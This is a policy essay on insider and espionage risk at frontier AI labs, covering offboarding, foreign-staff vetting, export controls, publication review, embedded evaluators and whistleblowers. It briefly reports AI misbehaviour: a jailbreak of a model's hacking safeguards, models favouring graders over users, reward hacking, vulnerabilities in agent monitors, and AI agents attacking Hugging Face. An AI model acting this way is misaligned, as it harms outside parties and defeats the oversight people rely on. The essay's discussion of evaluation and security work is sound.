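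A lab has complete control over removing access. When someone resigns, the lab can end their access to weights and sensitive compartments the same day and let them finish ordinary work. On their last day, it has to end all remaining access, including badges, shared links, chat groups, company accounts on personal devices, and the passwords and keys that programs use. AI agents that still run with the person's permissions are easy to forget. When a lab dismisses someone, it should cut off their access before the dismissal meeting begins, as the Opexus case showed.

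A resignation is also a good reason to review the person's logs. Checking the previous 90 days for everyone who leaves is fairer than choosing people by nationality or destination, and it would probably have caught Min. It would have missed Ding's main uploads, which he made at least seven months before he resigned. For people with the most sensitive access, the review should cover their whole time in the job.

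The exit interview can take half an hour. The lab collects equipment, asks about any files on personal devices, and gives the person a short written list of subjects that remain confidential. A general promise to protect "confidential information" won't help them decide what to leave out of a job interview. The lab should also warn them that fake consultancies may approach them, and give them a number to call if that happens. Few people who leave angry will call, so treating departing staff politely helps security to some extent.

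The law gives much weaker protection to what people remember. Trade-secret law can cover a formula that someone has memorised, but not their general skill and experience. A researcher who learned on an old project that a method fails will avoid it at her next company, perhaps without thinking of that knowledge as a secret. Her former employer would struggle to prove that she had used it.

California also makes it hard to stop staff from joining competitors. State law voids most agreements not to compete, and California courts have refused to block people from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably use what they know. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, beyond the fact that the person knows something valuable.

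There are safety reasons to keep these rules, because they help researchers leave a lab they consider reckless. A lab could still delay a departing researcher's move by offering three more months' pay to stay on staff without access to anything sensitive. For someone who earns $1 million a year, this would cost $250,000. By then, an insight that competitors will find within weeks would be out of date, but one that stays valuable for years would be almost as useful to a new employer as before.

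## Whether to restrict foreign nationals or vet by role

Access limits and monitoring apply to every employee, regardless of nationality. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, Trump administration officials floated a simpler rule that would deny foreign employees of American labs all access to frontier models, but industry objections kept it out of the June 2026 executive order on AI. The Just Security article argues instead that labs should vet people according to what their jobs let them access.

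### The case for each position

The strongest case for excluding foreign nationals starts with coercion. If a government threatens an engineer's parents, her employer can't protect them, and a background check done before the threat would have found nothing wrong with her. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A country could recover from losing some researchers to a ban, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. A ban would also spare labs from having to judge anyone's loyalty.

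The case against exclusion is that excluded researchers will keep working, possibly for a rival. A researcher who moves to Beijing takes years of skill and experience with her, and she can legally use most of that knowledge. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

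The choice between these positions depends partly on how many researchers a ban would drive away and how much more likely foreign nationals are to steal than their colleagues, but the evidence on both is poor.

### How many researchers are foreign

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A ban on foreign nationals would exclude a smaller share, because the 70% includes naturalized US citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

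The article also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which classifies researchers by where they took their first degree. It puts China's share of authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, at 38%, up from 29% five years earlier. It also reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That can't be true of everyone who studied AI in China, so the figure presumably covers a much narrower group.

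Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Caught in the Crossfire* that Chinese students on temporary visas earned 17% of the roughly 34,000 science and engineering doctorates that US institutions awarded in 2020. About 87% of such graduates in 2005–2015 intended to stay in the country. Labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so outsiders can't say how many people a ban on foreign nationals would remove from any of them.

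### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Anthropic received a government order on 12 June 2026 restricting its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards). In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Under US export rules, a foreign person is someone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

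The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Position of Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | First letter requires licences for both models | Barred from both |
| 26 June | Second letter exempts approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 | Free to use Mythos 5, still barred from Fable 5 |
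| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models | Free to use both |

The restrictions on staff therefore lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the withdrawal also covered releases to foreign persons inside the country.

The letter gave no reason for the order. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking tasks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the concern and that, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to take it seriously. These accounts concern what users might do with the models, and none mentions a suspect employee. The episode is therefore poor evidence that officials had found foreign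 staff to be a danger, but it showed how quickly a rule aimed at users can stop a lab's own researchers from working.

The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

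No general rule on labs' foreign staff appears to have followed by early December 2026. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it made sure US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request didn't restrict employees. Labs still have to plan for another sudden letter, because Lutnick withdrew the controls on two models without ruling out similar orders for others.

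### How deemed exports work

The June letter could apply to employees in San Francisco because US law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen when someone reads a file or listens to an explanation.

Suppose a lab wants to put a Chinese engineer with a work visa on a new project. It would need to answer four questions:

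1. Does the project involve controlled technology? Published information generally isn't controlled, and neither is most everyday software work.
2. Is the engineer a foreign person? If she had a green card, the deemed-export rule would not apply to her.
3. Does her country need a licence for this technology? The Commerce Department looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat someone born in China who had since become a Canadian citizen as Canadian.
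4. Does an exception apply? Some cover nationals of partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

If she needs a licence, the lab files an application for her alone, including her résumé, and keeps her off the controlled work until the government decides.

Frontier models make it harder to identify which technology is export-controlled. A 2025 rule extended export controls to some model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Even so, Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology themselves, for example if they explain how to make a weapon component. A lab can't predict everything a model will write, so it can't identify all its controlled technology by listing files.

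### What a technology control plan would allow

Companies in aerospace and chip-making handle this problem with a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI labs also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because file-access logs wouldn't show what a model had generated.

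To write such a plan, a lab would list its controlled technology and the jobs that touch it. It would then decide which jobs need a licence or a deeper check, build those limits into its computer systems and test regularly whether they work. The following table applies this to three Chinese nationals on work visas:

| Job | What she can reach | Likely treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who tests whether an unreleased model admits mistakes | The model's answers, through a logged tool that blocks weapons questions | No licence in most cases, but a check on continuing contacts and financial ties because the model is unreleased |
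| Weapons-risk evaluator who tries to get the model to explain how to make a chemical weapon | Answers that may themselves be controlled | Kept off these tests, or limited to ones covered by a licence |
| Engineer who can move weight files | The file that contains the whole model | The deepest check, and no ability to copy weights alone |

The Chinese evaluator has the biggest legal problem. The State Department runs separate rules on military technology and has a policy of refusing licences under them for Chinese nationals, so labs will probably exclude them from some weapons tests, according to Just Security. A British colleague might be able to do the same work with a licence. Export law therefore makes nationality matter even when a lab vets by role. But the lab would exclude the Chinese evaluator from only one kind of test, and she could still do other work on the same model.

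The engineer could do far more damage than the evaluator, yet export law might not require a licence for her to handle the weights. A lab that relied only on export compliance could restrict the evaluator and overlook the engineer. It could also overlook any US citizen in the engineer's job, because deemed-export rules don't apply to US citizens.

### What happened under the China Initiative

The US government has already tried a security programme focused on people with links to one country: the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Much of the criticism concerned its treatment of university scientists. Prosecutors often accused them of failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications, without alleging theft. Xie and colleagues report that the programme openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen.

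Several of the best-known prosecutions failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest in January 2021, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021. Prosecutors won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, for lying about his Chinese ties and for tax offences, but they did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

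The department ended the programme under that name in February 2022. The next day, *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, concluded that the programme had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. This criticism is fair for the university cases but too sweeping for the whole programme, because the department also listed under it the prosecution of Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation.

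Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent who worked at US universities. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2023. The main findings were:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
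| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (of those who had received one) | 45% |
| Fear conducting research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |

The sample wasn't random. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, circulated the survey through its members and 11 professional associations. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt harmed by the Initiative were more likely to answer, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Both problems would exaggerate the fear. The survey also excluded people working in industry, so the percentages don't describe staff at AI labs.

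Thinking about leaving is also much less serious than leaving. Xie and colleagues used surnames and the affiliations on scientific papers to count scientists of Chinese origin who moved from US to Chinese institutions. Their counts total 715 moves in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The number rose by 49% in the three years before the Initiative could have had much effect and by 40% in the three years after. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, summarised the published paper and reported that departures rose by 75% after 2018, with a third of those who left going to countries other than China. Neither figure shows how many would have left anyway, since Chinese universities were offering more money and prestige throughout the period.

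Even with these weaknesses, the survey suggests a problem for labs that rely on staff to report suspicious approaches. Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. Employees with the same fear about a lab's security forms have good reason to tell the lab as little as possible.

The programme may also have harmed research. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' foreign ties, researchers who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had suspended their funding for several years. Restricting foreign staff could similarly reduce an AI lab's output, although its research would depend less on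 government grants.

### What discrimination law allows

A lab generally can't adopt a ban based on national origin unless the government requires it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin in hiring, dismissal or work assignments. It protects people who work in the United States on temporary visas as well as citizens.

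In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Espinoza v. Farah* that Title VII doesn't ban rules that favour citizens unless they are a way of discriminating by national origin. But the Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting or dismissing citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Workers on temporary visas don't have the same protection under the Act, though other federal and state laws may protect them, including California's ban on national-origin discrimination.

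Both federal laws have exceptions for government requirements. Title VII lets an employer turn someone away if a statute or executive order imposes a national-security requirement on the job and the person doesn't meet it. The immigration law lets an employer require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract makes that necessary. A lab's own belief that Chinese staff are risky doesn't qualify for either exception.

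Anthropic could rely on a government order when it kept foreign staff away from its models in June 2026, but it could not have relied on that order if it had continued in July.

Without such an order or another legal requirement, a lab should not:

- reject applicants because they are Chinese, or take Chinese-born engineers off sensitive work;
- question only staff with Chinese names about relatives abroad;
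- demand US citizenship for a job that export law would let a permanent resident or refugee do.

Complying with export rules doesn't justify careless screening. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export checks had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A lab can collect the citizenship information it needs to decide whether someone requires an export licence, but it should keep this separate from the paperwork that proves a new employee's right to work.

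A lab may legally decide that only 50 people need access to its weights and vet all 50 in the same way. It can ask each of them about foreign funding, undeclared work and contact with foreign officials. Some of these questions will affect foreign-born staff more than other staff, so the lab should be able to explain why the job requires each question.

### How well nationality predicts spying

The known cases give little support for a ban based on nationality, but they don't prove that nationality is irrelevant.

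| Person | Nationality | Would a ban on foreign nationals have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese | Yes, unless he was a permanent resident and the ban exempted them |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, not convicted) | Saudi | Yes, but a ban covering only China and Russia would have missed him |
| Peter Williams, defence contractor | Australian | Yes, but a ban covering only rival states would have missed him |
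| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | US citizen | No |
| Jonathan Pollard, US Navy | US citizen | No |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | US citizen | No |

The Americans on this list are limited evidence about whether citizenship affects the risk of spying. Pollard and Ames held jobs reserved for citizens, so no foreign national could have committed the same crimes in those jobs. Herbig's study covered only Americans, so it can't show whether foreigners spy more or less often.

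The two AI-lab cases are equally weak evidence for restricting foreign nationals. Both men were foreign nationals, but that would happen by chance 16% of the time if foreign nationals made up 40% of lab employees and were no more likely than anyone else to be accused. One of the two men also hasn't stood trial.

Even if nationals of rival states are more dangerous on average, banning them may leave most of the risk in place. Imagine a lab with 3,000 employees, 300 of whom are nationals of rival states and are each five times as likely as any other employee to steal for a foreign government. If every other employee counts as one unit of risk, those 300 account for 1,500 of the 4,200 units, so banning them would remove 36% of the risk. A ban would remove more than half only if they were over nine times as likely to steal. Intelligence services could also respond by approaching more citizens,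 which would make the ban less effective.

Giving only 50 people direct access to the weights cuts the number who could copy them by more than 98%, whatever their nationality. The risk falls by less, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 50. The restriction also doesn't protect ideas that researchers across the lab already know.

Someone who favours exclusion could reply that a lab should do both. If five of the 50 came from rival states and the same fivefold difference applied, moving those five to other work would remove 36% of the remaining risk, and the lab would lose far fewer researchers than under a general ban. This argument is stronger than the one for a general ban, and answering it requires examining why those five might be more dangerous.

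### Relatives abroad

Foreign states can threaten some employees more easily than others. Chinese officials have more leverage over an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai than over one whose family lives in Ohio. The small number of known coercion cases doesn't show how large this danger is.

In the survey of Chinese-descent academics, 37% said they might feel unsafe because they feared that the US or Chinese government might target their family, friends or collaborators in retaliation for something they said or did. This suggests that some may fear China would harm their relatives, but the question combined two governments and three groups of people, so it can't show how many.

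Nationality is only a rough guide to this danger. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai faces the same pressure as a Chinese citizen with parents there, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California may face much less. A rule based on the export definition would miss the naturalised American and anyone with a green card, but would exclude the Chinese citizen with family in California if they had no green card. If a lab restricts people because they could be coerced, it should ask who could be threatened and by whom.

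For the few people with direct access to weights, a lab could ask everyone the same questions about close relatives within reach of a hostile intelligence service. Having such relatives shouldn't automatically exclude someone. The lab could first check whether two-person approval and tighter limits on copying would prevent the employee from delivering what a foreign service wanted. These controls also protect the employee, because a foreign service has less reason to threaten the family of someone who can't take the weights alone.

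These safeguards won't fully protect someone who carries valuable research ideas in her head, or whose colleague would approve a request without reading it. In a few cases the lab may have to offer such a person different work at the same pay and level. More of those offers will go to people born in China than to people born in France, which is unfair to researchers who have done nothing wrong. A ban on all foreign nationals would be unfair to far more people, and it wouldn't cover a naturalised engineer with parents in Shanghai, who would stay in her job with no extra protection.

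## What safety research needs to keep open

Safety researchers rely on people outside their lab to check results, find flaws and raise the alarm if managers don't. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or question any of those people. But openness covers at least six activities, each with different risks, so a lab can keep some open and restrict others.

| Activity | What a foreign service could gain | What safety would lose without it | A limit short of a ban |
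|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing findings | Usually little, sometimes details of a safeguard | Other labs couldn't check or use the results | Leave out the sensitive detail |
| Sharing methods between labs | Several labs' secrets from one leak | Each lab would repeat the others' mistakes | Share with named people for a stated purpose |
| Giving outside evaluators access | More insiders to recruit | The public would have only the company's word | Let them work on the lab's own devices, without copying weights |
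| Hosting visitors | Overheard talk, a photographed whiteboard, a hidden device | Informal criticism and new collaborations | Meet away from restricted work, with an escort |
| Moving between employers | Know-how in people's heads | Staff couldn't easily leave a lab they think reckless | A short period of paid leave |
| Warning the public | Perhaps a weakness nobody has fixed | Governments and users couldn't respond to a danger | Describe the danger publicly and give regulators the details |

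Labs can share a lot without giving away secrets. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither had to hand over its weights. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that such tests improve when organisations compare notes, because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

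### Sorting alignment research by what an adversary would gain

A lab can sort most alignment research by asking whether publication would help someone train a more capable model, cheat on a test or get past a safeguard. If it would do none of these, the work needs no security review. The answer depends on what a paper contains, so a safety team's paper that includes a training recipe should get the same scrutiny as any other team's.

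*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a general finding from work with OpenAI by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. As reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. A foreign lab that reads this will know to look for the same fault in its own models, which benefits everyone. The finding doesn't reveal how OpenAI designs its rewards, so there is no security reason to withhold it.

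OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) are more sensitive, because they would lose much of their value if their scenarios leaked into training data. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to review some of these unpublished tests. A lab can still publish what each test measures, how it scores answers and a sample of old scenarios. It can also use that sample to detect leaks. If a model admits its mistakes in 95% of published scenarios but only 70% of equally hard secret ones, it has probably learned the published ones.

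Some alignment methods also make models more capable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. A tool that shows why a run is teaching a model to cheat may also show why a run is failing. Suppose one run in four fails, and the tool lets engineers stop each failing run after a fifth of its planned computing. The lab would save 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, of its computing budget. A foreign lab that stole the tool would gain just as much, although its models might become safer too. A lab could publish the safety results of such a method at once and delay the engineering details for a fixed period.

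Research on weaknesses in a lab's defences should stay unpublished until the lab has fixed them, because the details would help attackers. In 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Once such flaws are fixed, publishing the details mostly helps other labs check their own monitors.

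### Who should decide borderline cases

The author's manager is a poor judge of borderline cases, because the manager may want to hold back a paper that would embarrass the company but wouldn't help a spy. A security officer isn't much better, because people will blame the officer for a leak but not for holding back a useful paper.

A lab could use a panel of three: a safety researcher from another team, a security officer, and an outside scientist appointed by the board. The author would answer the three sorting questions, and a reviewer would clear easy cases within two working days. The panel would have ten working days for the rest. It would need two votes to hold anything back, and a written reason that names the passage causing the problem. If it missed the deadline, the author could publish, unless the paper described a weakness that the lab was still fixing. No hold would last more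 than 90 days without approval from a board committee.

Suppose a lab writes 200 papers a year, sends 20 to the panel and holds ten of those for 90 days each. The holds would add up to about two and a half years of delay, compared with 100 years if the lab embargoed all 200 papers for six months.

Urgent warnings need a faster route. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). A publication panel should not be able to delay those reports.

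### Review systems that have been tried

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, after officials had worried for several years that the Soviet Union was exploiting American universities. The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. When the government funds such research and national security requires control of the results, it must classify them. It may not restrict unclassified results except as a statute provides. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money.

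The directive requires officials to decide early what to restrict, so scientists don't have to guess what falls into a vague category of "sensitive" work. But it has limited force. Universities have complained for years that agencies still put publication-approval clauses into unclassified contracts. The directive also excludes proprietary research, so it wouldn't stop an AI lab from suppressing a paper by its own staff. But a lab could adopt the same principle by telling researchers at the start of a project which results it might withhold.

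Cryptographers tried a voluntary system of review before publication. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might violate export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it within months after protests. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise, though Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse.

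The NSA seems to have objected to only a small share of the papers it saw. The weakness of voluntary review became clear in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Copies were already circulating among reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review works only if authors submit papers before sharing drafts and trust the reviewer's reasons. The NSA struggled to earn that trust because it often couldn't explain its objections without revealing secrets.

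AI labs now review their own papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One person told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. Someone close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security vulnerabilities.

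| System | Who decides | Time limit | Known delays or suppressed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | The agency that funds the research | Ideally before the award | No reliable total |
| Cryptography review | The author, after hearing from the NSA | None that bound the author | A few requests, including the Merkle paper |
| DeepMind's review, as reported | The company | Six months for strategic papers | One disputed case |

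Nobody has measured how much safety research AI labs suppress. Outsiders rarely learn about a paper that a lab never released, so a reported case could be the only one or one of a hundred. Labs could settle this by publishing how many safety papers they reviewed, delayed and blocked each year, without the titles.

### Evaluators who work inside labs

Outside testers used to get a model mainly in the weeks before its release. OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and others both early and near-final versions of o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model isn't enough, because some of the worst failures could happen during training or internal use. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site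 where developers share models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than final testing would have covered.

After that attack became public, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements, taken from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Mowshowitz, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

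| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
| Conditions on staff | No equity in Anthropic | Limits on which employees they can talk to | OpenAI screens and approves each person |
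| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories and decides what belongs in each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, which can use what employees said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |

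Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI has a reasonable security argument for withholding Slack, since access would expose evaluators to compartments unrelated to their work. It could instead let them search the channels of the teams they are assessing.

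Evaluators are insiders too, and a foreign service might find them more attractive than ordinary employees because they have access to several labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

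Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges objects that this compromises METR's independence. It is also a security problem, because people can reveal sensitive information to friends from other organisations over lunch as easily as strangers can draw it out of them at a conference.

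Labs can manage much of this risk by controlling what evaluators can take away. In Nevo's illustration, a chief executive is 98% sure that each person with access won't leak. On that assumption, giving six evaluators full read access to the weights, in addition to ten employees who already have it, would raise the chance of at least one leak from 18% to 28%. Evaluators, like most staff, rarely need that access. An evaluation group could also assign different people to different labs, so that nobody carries one company's secrets to another.

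Evaluators should face the same checks as employees with the same access, but the lab shouldn't have the final say, because it could then reject its toughest critic on vague security grounds. An independent vetting firm could do the check, and the lab could give its reasons for any refusal to someone at the evaluation group. Transluce can already take disagreements about access and other conditions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

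A lab needs to log which files evaluators open, but the logs also reveal what the evaluators are investigating. The security team should therefore keep the logs from the teams being evaluated unless there are signs of theft.

Redactions can leave readers unable to judge a finding. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full text, Anthropic refused. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify.

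METR handled this better in its February–March report, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said otherwise. Every evaluator should be free to make or withhold such a statement. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions.

### When security rules discourage whistleblowers

An employee who contacts a regulator about a dangerous model can look much like one who is leaking to a competitor. Both may collect internal documents, message a stranger and hide this from their managers. If a lab's monitoring picks up the regulator's address, the employee may lose her job before anyone reads her complaint. She may also decide not to complain, and nobody outside the lab would notice.

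OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter a week later, they denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared, but the dismissals can make colleagues more cautious either way.

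Several laws protect employees who report problems, though each has gaps.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
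| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal) | Any individual, including contractors | Trade secrets, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | Government officials and lawyers |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |

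SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent protected reports, and from punishing people who make them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief directors every quarter.

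SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover an engineer who doesn't work on safety risks, however serious the danger she notices. It probably doesn't cover METR's staff at Anthropic either, because they aren't Anthropic's employees. None of these laws generally protects someone who goes to a journalist, and SB 53 doesn't list outside safety groups among the people employees may tell.

According to NPR, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. This rule could help stop a spy from using an assessor to get secrets out, but it also stops a worried engineer from talking to the assessors in confidence. OpenAI could let employees approach assessors privately about safety and have the assessors report only requests for weights, passwords or other restricted files.

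A lab that monitors staff for espionage would need other safeguards as well:

- Its alerts should ignore messages to regulators, legislators and lawyers, unless the system also detects a transfer of weights or other material that the recipient plainly doesn't need.
- A leak investigation should start with evidence that restricted information has gone missing. An embarrassing newspaper story isn't enough.
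- The anonymous channel should run on systems that the security team can't read.
- Someone outside management should review any dismissal, demotion or loss of access within a year of a safety report.

A recruiter can exploit these exemptions by posing as a journalist or an official. A lab could pay for an independent lawyer who would check whether a supposed reporter or official is real, without telling the lab who asked. A recruited employee who is caught could also claim to be a whistleblower. That claim will usually be weak if he has copied the weights, since someone can describe a safety failure to the attorney general without them.

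### How far to lock labs down

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues for much tighter control, despite having written books about the harms of government secrecy. Arnold says that making labs disclose their safety tests does nothing to stop Chinese spies. Prosecutors usually act after a theft, when it is too late to get the secrets back, and secure buildings and supply chains take years to prepare. Arnold therefore wants rules that tighten with a model's risk. The riskiest models, and the methods used to build them, would become state secrets that only government-cleared staff could work on.

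The case for secrecy is persuasive for weights. A lab can guard them very tightly with little loss to safety, because researchers can still publish what they learn from a model. The case is much less persuasive for methods, because some of them make models honest or reveal when they aren't. If the government classified those, a lab that found a flaw in a common training technique couldn't warn a foreign lab that used it, or an American university whose staff had no clearances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for ideas than for weights, because protecting ideas means restricting more of people's daily work.

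Cleared inspectors could check secret work, as they do at nuclear sites, and Arnold could raise this in reply. But there would be few inspectors, and they would depend on the government whose programme they were inspecting.

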